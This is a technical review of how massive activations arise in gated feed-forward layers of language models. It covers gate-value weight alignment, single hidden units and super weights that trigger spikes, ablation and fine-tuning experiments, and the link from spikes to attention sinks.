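This solution is also the best one. The first coordinates of u and g affect only the output for x₁, and the second coordinates affect only the output for x₂, so the problem splits into two. For large K, each has its lowest loss at the weights given above. With K = 101 and μ = 1, c is 10 and the objective is about 201. A unit with aligned weights cannot output a negative number, so the closest it can get to the target of −101 is 0, and its lowest objective is about 5,201. A trainable output weight doesn't help the aligned unit, since it multiplies both outputs by the same number. At a finite K, the sigmoid is slightly below 1, which shifts the best weights by about 0.01% here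 but leaves them exactly orthogonal.

Changing the targets changes the cosine. With μ = 1 and the sigmoid taken as 1, the best weights are:

| Target for x₁ | Target for x₂ | Value weights u | Gate weights g | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 101 | (10, −10) | (10, −10) | 1 |
| 101 | −26 | (10, 5) | (10, −5) | 0.6 |
| 101 | −101 | (10, 10) | (10, −10) | 0 |
| −101 | −101 | (−10, 10) | (10, −10) | −1 |

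The inputs and the penalty are the same in every row. Only the signs and sizes of the outputs that reduce the loss differ.

### When the weights do align

The table suggests the condition under which the theorem's conclusion is right: the unit must be useful in one sign only. The matrix A makes this precise. A token with a closed, saturated gate contributes nothing, because its σ is 0. On an open token, λₙ is positive if a larger value would lower the loss and negative if a smaller one would. Suppose a larger value would help on every open token. Then all λₙ are positive, and for any vector v,

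v · Av = Σ λₙ (v · xₙ)² ≥ 0

A matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so the opposed part q, which would need the eigenvalue −1, must be zero, and u = g. If a smaller value would help on every open token, p must be zero instead and u = −g. The weights still align if some tokens push the other way, as long as those pushes are too weak to create an eigenvalue of −1.

A unit that spikes with the same sign on a few first tokens and delimiters, and has small activations elsewhere, is a natural candidate for aligned gate and value weights. A unit with anti-aligned weights would spike with a negative value. Fishman and colleagues found one unit of each kind.

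The split into p and q also shows how alignment could develop, which a statement about end points cannot show. Under plain gradient descent with an open, saturated gate, a loss that keeps pushing the unit's value upwards makes p grow and q shrink, both exponentially. Suppose u and g start out orthogonal and equally long, and the push is equally strong in every direction of the plane they span. By the time p has grown by a factor of 2.7 and q has shrunk by the same factor, the cosine between u and g has risen from 0 to 0.96, and both vectors are 1.9 times as long. The weights would therefore align and grow at the same time. Fishman and colleagues saw this between 125 and 210 billion tokens, and noted it without offering an explanation.

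Weight decay matters less in this account than in the theorem. A step of weight decay shrinks u and g by the same fraction, so only the gradient of the loss can change the angle between them. Weight decay can still help indirectly. It keeps the unit's output slightly below the level that would minimize the loss, so the gradient never quite reaches zero, and it removes components of the weights that no input maintains. Fishman and colleagues argue that even very weak decay is enough, and that weaker decay strengthens the effect because the weight vectors grow longer. The direct test is to retrain a model without weight decay.

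### Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which divides each weight's loss gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. It shrinks the weight separately, by a fixed fraction, whereas an L2 penalty would add the shrinkage to the gradient before the division. If training settles, the gradient update and the shrinkage balance as though each weight had an L2 penalty with strength proportional to its typical gradient size. The strength therefore differs from weight to weight, and between g and u.

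With unequal penalties, the relations u = Ag and g = Au no longer hold, and the two vectors need not have equal length. They can still align. If u and g are identical and the gate is saturated, they receive identical gradients, so AdamW updates them identically and they stay identical. But the argument that a push in one direction forces them to align no longer holds as stated. Dong and colleagues trained with AdamW but describe weight decay as L2 regularization when they cite the theorem. Models also stop training after a set number of tokens, with the learning rate on a schedule, so most of their weights need not be near a stationary point.

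The gate condition is better supported, at least for one unit. Fishman and colleagues plotted the gate inputs of an outlier unit for all tokens in one batch after 200 billion tokens of training. About 99% of the inputs had an absolute value above 1, and about 96.5% had one above 2.7. An input of 1 does not saturate the gate, and even at 2.7 the term that the proof drops adds 17% to the gate's gradient, compared with 3% at 5. The assumption is therefore a decent approximation if most inputs lie well beyond 2.7.

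For ordinary units it looks much worse. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured ten gated models and found that between 62% and 83% of gates were closed (g · x ≤ 0) at a given token. A closed gate isn't necessarily saturated, because Swish dips to about −0.28 for inputs just below zero before it flattens out. A mildly closed gate therefore multiplies the unit's value by a small negative number.

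Averaged over directions, the next gated layer cancelled 15% to 46% of anything added to the residual stream, and leaks from closed gates accounted for most of this in all ten models. To test this link, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The usual tendency of neighbouring layers to write against each other disappeared, and the loss rose by 0.165. The tendency remained in a control run with the same extra training and an unchanged gate function. Leaks this large need many closed gates with inputs only slightly below zero, where the sigmoid is still changing.

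The symmetry that the proof relies on fails in this range. At a gate input of −2, the value weights' equation multiplies the sample by σ = 0.12, while the gate weights' equation multiplies it by σ + zσ′ = −0.09. Because the same token gives the two weight vectors gradients of opposite sign, there is no reason to expect them to converge. The theorem's setting therefore describes outlier units far better than it describes the rest of the layer.

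### How common is alignment?

Fishman and colleagues plotted two units, one aligned and one anti-aligned, chosen because they produced outliers. Sun and colleagues likewise describe the gate and value weights as "highly collinear" in units that cause massive activations. Neither observation shows how common alignment is among units that weren't selected for extreme activations.

Dong and colleagues measured the absolute cosine between each hidden unit's gate and value weights and averaged it over all units in each layer. This average rose steadily during pretraining. It was higher in a Qwen model than in GLA, a model with linear attention but the same type of feed-forward layer. The Qwen model also had heavier-tailed activations.

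This average doesn't show which units moved. For two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the expected absolute cosine is about 0.012. An increase to 0.05 could mean that 4% of the units had become perfectly aligned, or that every unit had drifted slightly from orthogonality. Taking absolute values also hides the difference between aligned and anti-aligned units. The curves show that alignment increases. Dong and colleagues present them as confirmation that prolonged training with weight decay induces alignment, but without a comparison run that omits weight decay, the curves can't show that it is responsible.

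The best evidence on individual units comes from *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), which reports the cosines between the three weight vectors of every hidden unit in 12 models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two Qwen2.5 models. The absolute cosine between gate and value weights was "mostly concentrated around zero", but almost every layer contained outliers with much larger cosines.

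Their classification of OLMo 7B gives a partial count of units whose gate and value weights align. It sorts the model's 352,256 hidden units by whether the output weights resemble the gate weights, the value weights, both or neither, with an absolute cosine of 0.5 as the cutoff. Among the 159,879 units whose output weights resemble at least one of the two, the gate–value cosine passes the cutoff in 1,113, or 0.7%. The table doesn't break down the other 192,377 units by gate–value cosine.

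Of the 1,113 strongly aligned or anti-aligned units in this count, 217 (19%) have output weights that clearly single out or separate particular words in the vocabulary, compared with 0.8% of all units in the model. Such units are mostly in the last layers and appear to adjust the prediction of the next token. Spikes also occur in late layers, so some of these units may be spike units. But the aligned units as a whole are not obviously spike units, since some have an ordinary function.

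Gerstner and Schütze examined six late-layer OLMo 7B units in detail and recorded their most extreme values on 20 million tokens of training text. They chose the units for being easy to interpret, so these are not typical. Because a unit's overall scale is partly arbitrary, the useful comparison is between the positive and the negative extreme in each row:

| Layer and unit | Gate–value cosine | Largest positive value | Largest negative value |
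|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 4737 | 0.53 | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 29, 10900 | 0.50 | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 28, 9766 | 0.48 | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29, 4180 | −0.03 | 14.41 | −2.31 |
| 30, 10972 | −0.45 | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| 31, 9634 | −0.72 | 5.12 | −3.48 |

A unit's extreme values depend as much on which inputs occur as on the angle between its gate and value weights. Unit 4180 in layer 29 has almost orthogonal weights, yet its positive extreme is six times as large as its negative one. Unit 9634 in layer 31 has strongly anti-aligned weights, which allow negative values about six times as large as the positive ones. Its most extreme value was still positive, and Gerstner and Schütze note with surprise that it often activates positively.

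Unit 4180 also illustrates why a unit that works mainly in one sign might stay unaligned. Its gate and value weights both respond to signs that a word for a place, such as "here" or "therein", should follow, but they respond to different aspects of those signs. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and explain it geometrically. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 0.7 with (1, 1). If a unit's gate and value weights are both (1, 0), it gives a positive output through an open gate on half of the plane. If the gate is (1, 0) and the value is (0, 1), it does so on only a quarter, so it detects the concept more precisely.

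This fits the condition for alignment derived above. An aligned unit fires on every token whose input points roughly along its weights, including tokens where its output is unhelpful. On those tokens the loss pushes its value down, which makes some of the λₙ negative and favours weights that differ. A unit that detects a single distinctive input, such as the first token of a text, rarely fires on such tokens. That would explain why alignment appears in spike units and is rare elsewhere, but it remains a conjecture because these studies do not plot each unit's gate–value cosine against the largest value the unit reaches.

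## Can a massive activation be traced to a single hidden unit?

A massive activation sits in a residual channel, and a hidden unit can reach that channel only through its output weights. If Dₖᵢ is the output weight that links hidden unit i to residual channel k, the feed-forward layer adds

yₖ = Dₖ₁s₁ + Dₖ₂s₂ + … + Dₖₘsₘ

to channel k. One term might supply nearly all of a massive activation, or thousands of moderate terms might add up to it.

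Sun and colleagues found that one or two early feed-forward layers write the extreme values into the residual stream in all seven Llama and Qwen models they examined. The middle layers add amounts typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, and a few late layers write the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the source is the second feed-forward layer.

### One large eigenvalue per channel

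Sun and colleagues derived the size of these values from the weights. They ran 1,024 sentences through Llama 2 7B and compared the vector of all gate inputs in the source layer with the same vector after Swish. On spike tokens, its direction and length hardly changed. They therefore replaced Swish(z) with z, which turns each unit's value into a plain product of two projections. The amount that channel k receives becomes a quadratic form, a sum of products of pairs of input entries:

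yₖ ≈ Σ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) = x · Sₖx, with Sₖ = ½ Σ Dₖᵢ (gᵢuᵢᵀ + uᵢgᵢᵀ)

Each residual channel has its own matrix Sₖ, which depends only on the weights. For most channels, no eigenvalue of Sₖ stands out. For the channels that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and its eigenvector is nearly the same for all of them. Call this shared direction t, with length 1, and call channel k's large eigenvalue Λₖ. Then

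yₖ ≈ Λₖ (t · x)²

RMSNorm gives x the length √n, so t · x equals √n cos θ, where θ is the angle between the input and t. Squaring gives

yₖ ≈ Λₖ n cos² θ

The paper prints the last step as Λₖ √n cos θ, which must be a misprint because the line before it squares the projection. The last step should be Λₖ n cos² θ. With n = 4,096 and Λₖ = 1, an input in a random direction has a cosine of about 1/64 and adds about 1 to the channel. An input with a cosine of 0.5 adds 1,024, and a perfectly aligned one adds 4,096. The printed formula would give 32 and 64 for the last two.

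The shared direction explains why the channels with massive activations spike together and why their sizes keep nearly the same ratios from token to token. It triggers all of these channels, and the ratios of their sizes are the ratios of the Λₖ.

A single hidden unit's term in Sₖ has only two nonzero eigenvalues, which are Dₖᵢ/n times the largest and smallest values that the unit can reach through an open gate. Their sizes depend on the angle between the unit's gate and value weights. If the cosine is 0.9, the first eigenvalue is 19 times as large as the second, and if the weights are perfectly aligned, only the first remains. The eigenvectors depend on gᵢ and uᵢ but not on the channel. One aligned unit with a few large output weights would thus produce the pattern that Sun and colleagues found, with one large eigenvalue per spike channel and the same eigenvector across those channels.

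Sun and colleagues found that the spike channels have unusually large output weights for certain hidden units, but the eigenvalues can't show how many units contribute to a massive activation. Several units with nearly parallel gate and value weights would produce the same eigenvalue pattern as a single unit.

### One input channel and one hidden unit

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted the hidden units involved in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048 residual channels and 8,192 hidden units per layer. They fed the model sequences of five random tokens to rule out effects of meaning. In the sequence they plot, channel 894 of the normalized input to the second feed-forward layer had a value of 8.8 on the first token, while every other channel stayed below 2 in absolute value. On the four later tokens, channel 894 stayed between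 −0.8 and 1.1. The layer's output had massive activations, which reach about 400 in this model, only on the first token.

To explain why one channel could matter so much, Mao and colleagues proved a theorem about any SwiGLU layer in which one input channel grows while the others stay fixed. Let c be that channel's value, and let Gⱼ and Uⱼ be unit j's gate and value weights for that channel.

1. The gate input is cGⱼ plus a constant, and the value is cUⱼ plus another constant. As c grows, the constants matter less and less.
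2. If Gⱼ is positive, the gate opens and Swish returns about cGⱼ. If Gⱼ is negative, Swish returns almost 0 and the unit drops out.
3. The value of an open unit therefore approaches c²GⱼUⱼ.
4. The layer's output approaches c² times a weighted sum of the directions of the units' output weights. Unit j's coefficient in this sum is αⱼ = GⱼUⱼ‖dⱼ‖ if its gate is open and 0 if it is closed.

If the channel instead takes large negative values, the units with negative Gⱼ open. The coefficient includes the length of each unit's output weight vector, so it can be used to compare units even though the scale of a hidden value is partly arbitrary.

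The theorem holds for every channel of every SwiGLU layer, so the reason only one channel triggers massive activations lies in the trained weights. Mao and colleagues calculated the coefficients for all 2,048 channels of the layer. For channel 894, one of the 8,192 hidden units, unit 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients. No other channel's coefficients are as concentrated in a single unit. Unit 1417's output weights are large in the same few residual channels as the massive activations, so these weights determine which channels spike.

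Mao and colleagues then tested the layer on random inputs. They drew each channel's value independently from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few very large ones, and gave it a random sign. They ran the layer with the largest value swapped into channel 894, then into channel 0, and then into channel 1742. Massive activations appeared only when channel 894 held the largest value, and they grew from about 40 to about 400 as the distribution became more extreme. A large value in channel 894 is enough to produce a massive activation, whatever the other channels contain. The experiment doesn't establish that the massive activation at the first token of a real text depends on this channel alone.

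The same procedure on five other models gave two or three units in each:

| Model | Feed-forward layer, counting from 1 | Trigger channel | Sign of the trigger | Dominant hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 1417 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
| QwQ 32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 |
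| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 |

For this table, Mao and colleagues took the three units with the largest coefficients and kept those whose output weights had an absolute cosine above 0.9 with the layer's actual output. The table therefore can't show an effect spread over more than three units, or over units that write very different patterns. They also acknowledge that some models spread the effect over several channels or units. In QwQ 32B, several of the channels that differed most between the first and second tokens already carried massive activations, so Mao and colleagues skipped these and took the next candidate.

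Near-duplicate units weaken the claim about a single unit less than it may seem, because the near-duplicates in the table need only have similar output weights. Units that write the same pattern may still respond to different inputs. If two units had identical gate and value weights, one could replace them with a single unit whose output weights are the sum of theirs, without changing the layer's function.

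### Does the gate have to act like the identity?

Mao and colleagues reject the step in which Sun and colleagues replace Swish(z) with z. They repeated the comparison of gate inputs before and after Swish on the first tokens of their random sequences. If Swish left these inputs unchanged, both numbers below would be 1.

| Model | Cosine between the vectors before and after Swish | Length after Swish divided by length before |
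|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that only Llama 2 7B approximately satisfies the assumption. Sun and colleagues measured it in the same model, and noted that other models share the mechanism but differ in the details. The two groups therefore agree on the measurement but disagree about how far the derivation extends.

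A low cosine doesn't rule out a quadratic spike, because the cosine covers all hidden units and the spike depends on very few. Suppose a layer has three units with gate inputs of 50, −40 and −40. Swish turns these into 50, 0 and 0, and the cosine between the vectors before and after Swish is only 0.66. The first unit's value is still the product of its two projections, as Sun and colleagues assume. The error comes from the other two units, which contribute nothing to the real output because their gates are closed, but whose products are still included in the matrix Sₖ.

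This error could be severe in Qwen2.5 1.5B. If all its gates were saturated, the squares of the two numbers in the table would both equal the share of the gate inputs' squared length that belongs to open gates. Those squares are about 5% and 2%, so most of the terms in Sₖ would then describe products that the layer never computes.

The remedy is to sum only over units whose gates are open on the spike token, as Mao and colleagues' theorem does by setting αⱼ to 0 for closed units. This restriction also corrects the prediction for −x. The form x · Sₖx has the same value for x and −x, but in the real layer −x closes the gates that x opens, so each model's trigger works in only one direction.

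After this correction, the two accounts give the same formula for Llama 3.2 1B. If the direction t lies exactly along the axis of channel 894, (t · x)² is the square of that channel's value. A channel value of 8.8 gives a square of about 78, so a massive activation of 400 requires a Λₖ of about 5. Mao and colleagues measure the input after RMSNorm's gains, while Sun and colleagues fold the gains into the weights, which changes Λₖ but not the argument. The quadratic growth and the fixed ratios between spike channels still hold, but the assumption that the whole gate vector passes through Swish unchanged does not generalize. The accounts still differ on whether the trigger is one channel or a direction that involves many.

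### Aligned along the whole vector, or in one entry?

The collinearity that Sun and colleagues report suggests that a spike unit's gate and value weight vectors are aligned across all their entries, whereas Mao and colleagues' coefficient uses only one entry from each vector.

One shared entry can produce a high cosine by itself. Suppose the gate weights and value weights both have an entry of size a for the trigger channel, and their remaining entries form unrelated vectors of length r. The cosine between gate and value weights is then about

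a² / (a² + r²)

If a equals r, the cosine is 0.5. If a is three times r, it is 0.9, even though the two vectors agree in only one entry out of thousands. A unit could therefore have a high cosine without satisfying the alignment theorem's conclusion that the vectors match in every entry. Recalculating the cosine with the trigger channel removed from both vectors would distinguish a match in that one channel from a match in every entry.

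Another experiment by Mao and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They took ten ordinary sentences, set channel 894 on the first token to various values, and measured the attention that token received in the next layer, which is normally very high. The attention stayed at its usual level for every value down to about −2.5 but had collapsed by the time the value reached about −7.5.

Setting channel 894 to 0 removes its contribution to the gate input and value of every unit. If the attention reflects whether unit 1417 fires, the other 2,047 channels must have been enough to open its gate. Together they contribute as much as a value of roughly 2.5 to 7.5 in channel 894 would, compared with the channel's normal value of 8.8. By this estimate, channel 894 supplies between half and four-fifths of the gate input on a first token.

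The estimate is rough, because a much smaller spike might draw the same attention. Still, it contradicts the claim that a single channel controls the emergence of massive activations. Channel 894 contributes the most to a direction that includes other channels.

*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) also describes the trigger as a direction. It approximates parts of the network by a matrix and finds that the matrix's leading right singular vector, the input direction that the matrix stretches most, triggers tokens with very large norms. This analysis does not identify a specific input channel or hidden unit as the trigger.

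Rotating the residual stream, as QuaRot does, and absorbing the rotation into the weights spreads the content of channel 894 over all 2,048 channels. Unit 1417 keeps the same value on every token because its dot products with the input don't change. The concentration of the spike in one hidden unit therefore doesn't depend on the residual stream's coordinates, but the trigger's position on a channel axis does and needs its own explanation.

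### Different methods find the same units

Two earlier studies had searched for the source of massive activations by other routes, and both arrived at hidden units.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for individual output weights that produce massive activations. They ran one prompt through a model and recorded the largest input and the largest output of the down-projection in each layer. Where both spiked, they used the input spike to identify a hidden unit and the output spike to identify a residual channel. They call the weight connecting the two a super weight. They set it to zero and repeated the search until the spikes had mostly disappeared. Most models had no more than three super weights. Phi-3 mini had the most, with six, but these belong to only two hidden units, each of which writes to the same three residual channels.

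In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) fed each model the beginning-of-sequence token, found the early layer where the hidden vector spiked, and ranked that vector's units by absolute value. They call the gate and value weights of the top units massive weights.

| Model | Mao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Oh and colleagues, two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10411, 7890 | 7890 | 7890, 10411 |
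| Llama 2 13B | not tested | 7678 | 7678, 8811 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2427, 198 (in DeepSeek-R1 8B) | not listed | 2427, 198 |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 7310 | 7310, 8572 |
| Phi-3 mini | not tested | 808, 2723 | 808, 340 |

The methods give closely matching results, although they start from different inputs and measure different quantities. In Llama 2 7B, Mao and colleagues and Oh and colleagues find the same pair, and Yu and colleagues find one of the two. DeepSeek made its 8B model by further training a Llama model, and the same two units dominate in both. Yu and colleagues likewise find that super weights in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B have the same coordinates in the instruction-tuned versions as in the originals.

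Unit 7310 also tops the list in one expert of Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the developer of Mistral 7B. Unit numbers are arbitrary, so two independently trained models would have the same top unit only once in thousands of attempts. Mixtral and Mistral 7B probably share weights from an earlier stage of training.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested whether the prompt matters by running 1,000 WikiText-2 passages through OLMo 1B and recording which output weights produced the largest spikes. Nine positions appeared for every passage, and only 58 appeared for any passage. So after pretraining, the same few units produce the spikes regardless of the text. These results come from finished models, so they don't show when the units took on this role.

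### Removing one weight or a few units

In the original Llama 7B, the super weight connects hidden unit 7003 to residual channel 3968. Yu and colleagues set this weight to zero and compared the result with removing the 7,000 other weights of largest magnitude, some of them larger than the super weight.

| Llama 7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
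| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Removing the weight also changed which words the model predicted. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. The damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Zeroing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%, so about a quarter of it came from elsewhere, presumably from other hidden units that write to the same channel. Restoring the massive activation by hand recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The super weight multiplies unit 7003's value on every token, so removing it also deletes the unit's contribution to channel 3968 on tokens without a spike. The recovery may be even smaller than reported, because two of the seven restored scores, on HellaSwag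 and Winogrande, match the unchanged model's scores to the last digit, which could be a copying error.

In the layer where the hidden vector first spikes, Oh and colleagues removed the top five units by setting their gate and value weights to zero, which makes their values zero on every token. They also ran the reverse test, removing every unit in that layer except the top five.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Top five units removed | All other units in the layer removed |
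|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single unit in that layer restored average accuracy on five tests almost to its original level. The largest models needed about 30 units.

This meets one of the conditions for training to privilege individual units, that the model relies on a computation in single units. But it applies to only one layer, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests understates the damage from removing the other units. When only the top five units remained, the average perplexity of Llama 3 8B over three text collections rose from 8.2 to 21.0. Setting a unit to zero also removes a value that every later layer received throughout training. The collapse shows that the trained model needs the spike, but a constant might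 work as well as a unit that responds to its input.

The dependence varies across models. Mixtral loses a good deal of accuracy when its top 50 units in the affected expert are removed, but does not collapse. Phi-3 medium, with 14 billion parameters, is affected much less by the removal than Phi-3 mini. Gemma 2 models lose almost no accuracy even when all the gate and value weights in the layer are set to zero. Oh and colleagues point out that Gemma 2 applies an extra normalization to the output of each layer and that its hidden spikes are much smaller.

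### Super weights in fine-tuning

If a handful of weights matter so much, training only those weights might be an efficient way to adapt a model. To test this, Subramanian and colleagues first repeated the removal experiment in five models, using the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had identified. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 13.1 to 47,951 in OLMo 1B and from 9.5 to 3,543 in Phi-3 mini, and it became infinite in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

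In five other models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, Subramanian and colleagues instead zeroed the two largest output weights, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models, but this test doesn't support that conclusion because it chose weights differently. A super weight need not be among the largest weights, as the Llama 7B experiment showed. Mao and colleagues found a dominant unit in Llama 3.2 1B, and ranking weights by size could easily miss it. Gemma 2 is the better candidate for a real exception, because Oh and colleagues' experiment affected it so little.

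Subramanian and colleagues ran their training experiment on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four possible answers. OLMo 1B answered 60.7% correctly before this training. When they trained only its 100 largest weights and froze the rest, accuracy fell to 25.3%, about chance. Training up to 8,192 of the largest weights didn't help, and neither did adding each weight's neighbours in the matrix. Training 4,096 randomly chosen output weights raised accuracy to 64.2%, though in a single run. LoRA, which updates a whole matrix through two much smaller ones, reached 68.8% when applied to the down-projections.

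Subramanian and colleagues propose a feedback loop as the cause. An output weight multiplies its hidden unit's value, so when that value is extreme, changing the weight has an outsized effect on the residual stream, which produces large gradients. Training changed the selected weights by 8% on average and by up to 31%.

But Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors of up to three and found that some amplification left accuracy unchanged or slightly improved it, so changing one super weight by 8% is unlikely to destroy a model. They list only two super weights for OLMo 1B, which means that most of the 100 to 8,192 weights in the training experiment were large but were not super weights. The collapse more likely came from many large weights changing at once than from any special property of the few that produce massive activations.

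## What do the extreme units respond to, and what do they do?

The same few hidden units produce the spikes in almost any passage, although the passages have little in common except a first token and, usually, some punctuation.

### Almost any token spikes if it comes first

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a sequence and checked for massive activations. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens became spike tokens there, and few did at later positions. In Llama 2 7B, only 113 of 32,000 tokens failed to spike. These were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, had barely moved from their initial values, so the exceptions aren't evidence that meaning is the trigger either.

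Position matters because of how attention works. In an attention layer, each token assigns weights that add up to 1 to itself and the tokens before it, and receives a weighted sum of their contents. The layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The first token has nothing before it, so its weight on itself is always 1 in every head. For that token, the layer's output reduces to

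output = Mx

where x is the token's normalized vector and M is a fixed matrix, the product of each head's value and output weights summed over heads. For later tokens the weights depend on the text, but M is the same for every prompt. Training can therefore shape M so that it turns almost any first token towards the direction that triggers the spike.

RMSNorm also contributes, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. In Qwen3-4B, the spike arises in layer 7. The first token's input to that feed-forward layer is much longer than the other tokens' inputs, because its entries concentrate in channels with large gains. For example, if there are two channels with gains of 2 and 0.5, normalization gives every input a length of 1.41 before the gains are applied. An input entirely in the first channel then has a length of 2.83, and one entirely in the second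 has a length of 0.71.

### Delimiters take a similar route

According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of full stops and newlines align almost exactly with the normalization gains of the early attention layers. These tokens have unusually large norms after normalization, and in many heads a delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever precedes it. It therefore receives little information from other tokens, much like a first token, and the same fixed matrices push it towards the trigger direction.

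Models differ in which tokens they treat this way. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, sorted them into three groups:

- **The first token only:** Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2.
- **The first token and the first full stop or newline:** Llama 2 7B.
- **The first token, several delimiters and some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of":** Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B and Phi-2.

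Self-attention can't fully explain why delimiters spike. In Llama 2 7B only the first full stop spikes, whereas every full stop should spike if each attended to itself regardless of context. Oh and colleagues found a similar dependence on earlier tokens in Mistral 7B, where the first delimiter spiked but an ordinary first token did not. When they put the beginning-of-sequence token at the start, it spiked and the delimiter stopped spiking. When they inserted it after the delimiter, both spiked. Information about earlier tokens must therefore reach the delimiter before its spike forms, which the self-attention account leaves out.

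### Repeated words trigger the same units

Long runs of a single repeated word also set off the spikes. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ranked the hidden units by the length of each one's contribution to the residual stream on the beginning-of-sequence token. They then set the top candidates to zero to see which were responsible for the long vectors. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they found the same pairs of units as Oh and colleagues.

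The same units became highly active when a prompt repeated one word many times. The repeated token's residual vector grew with the number of copies until it was about as long as that of the beginning-of-sequence token. This took about 450 copies in the original Llama 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Setting the units to zero shortened the vectors of both tokens, so the length of both depends on these units.

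Yona and colleagues explain this with a theorem. A token that attends only to copies of itself receives the same content as a token that attends only to itself. As the number of copies grows, the share of attention to the text before them shrinks towards zero, so the last copy's representation approaches that of a lone token.

In Llama 2, spikes can occur without exact repetition. Yona and colleagues found that a single head in the first attention layer is enough to mark many tokens as first, and that different groups of tokens use different heads. Two different tokens from the same group, such as "Sch" followed by "Com", both acquired unusually long vectors. This grouping seems specific to Llama 2. Some words, including "dust", produced no spike however often the prompt repeated them.

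The spike units therefore respond to tokens whose early attention output contains little besides the token's own content or similar content, not directly to position. In ordinary text this mostly happens at the first position. The detection starts upstream of the spike units. Yona and colleagues report that in Llama 2, the gate input of unit 912 in the first feed-forward layer perfectly separates first tokens from all others.

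### From a spike to an attention sink

After the feed-forward layer writes a spike, the next normalization divides the residual vector by its root mean square, which leaves the spike channels large and shrinks the rest to almost nothing. Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded a largest residual value of about 2,600 in Llama 2 7B, where the median was 0.2. Because the spike channels keep nearly the same ratios from token to token, every spike token enters the next layer as nearly the same sparse vector.

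Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of Llama 2 7B's spike tokens differed before the spike layer but had cosine similarities close to 1 with one another after it. Shi and colleagues found the same for first tokens across inputs from different tasks in Qwen3-4B. That model has no beginning-of-sequence token, so its first tokens were different words, and the similarity must have come from the layers.

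The constant vector then affects attention. Each head multiplies a token's normalized vector by one matrix to get its query and by another to get its key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A nearly constant vector therefore gives a nearly constant key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that in a given head, the keys of spike tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions, so a head can learn queries that always score well against them.

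A spike token can draw most of the attention with only a slightly positive score if the other scores are negative. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative after the spike layer, while scores against a spike token's key were slightly positive. Suppose a token has a score of 1 with a spike token and −3 with each of 20 other tokens. Softmax gives the spike token 73% of the attention. A token that draws a large share of attention whatever its meaning is called an attention sink.

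A head that attends mostly to the sink also receives nearly the same content every time, since the sink's value vector comes from the same constant input. Its output is then close to a fixed vector that carries no information about the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret this as a way to switch a head off when it has nothing useful to contribute. In heads without a sink, the queries are about as close to the ordinary keys as to the spike token's key.

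Mao and colleagues tested the causal link in Llama 3.2 1B by overwriting channel 894 on the first token. They measured a sink score, the share of attention that the first token receives in the next layer, averaged over heads and over all tokens in the sentence. The score fell from 0.89 at the channel's normal value to about 0.46 when they set the channel to −7.5 or lower, and the massive activations disappeared. The standard deviation across the ten sentences stayed below 0.03.

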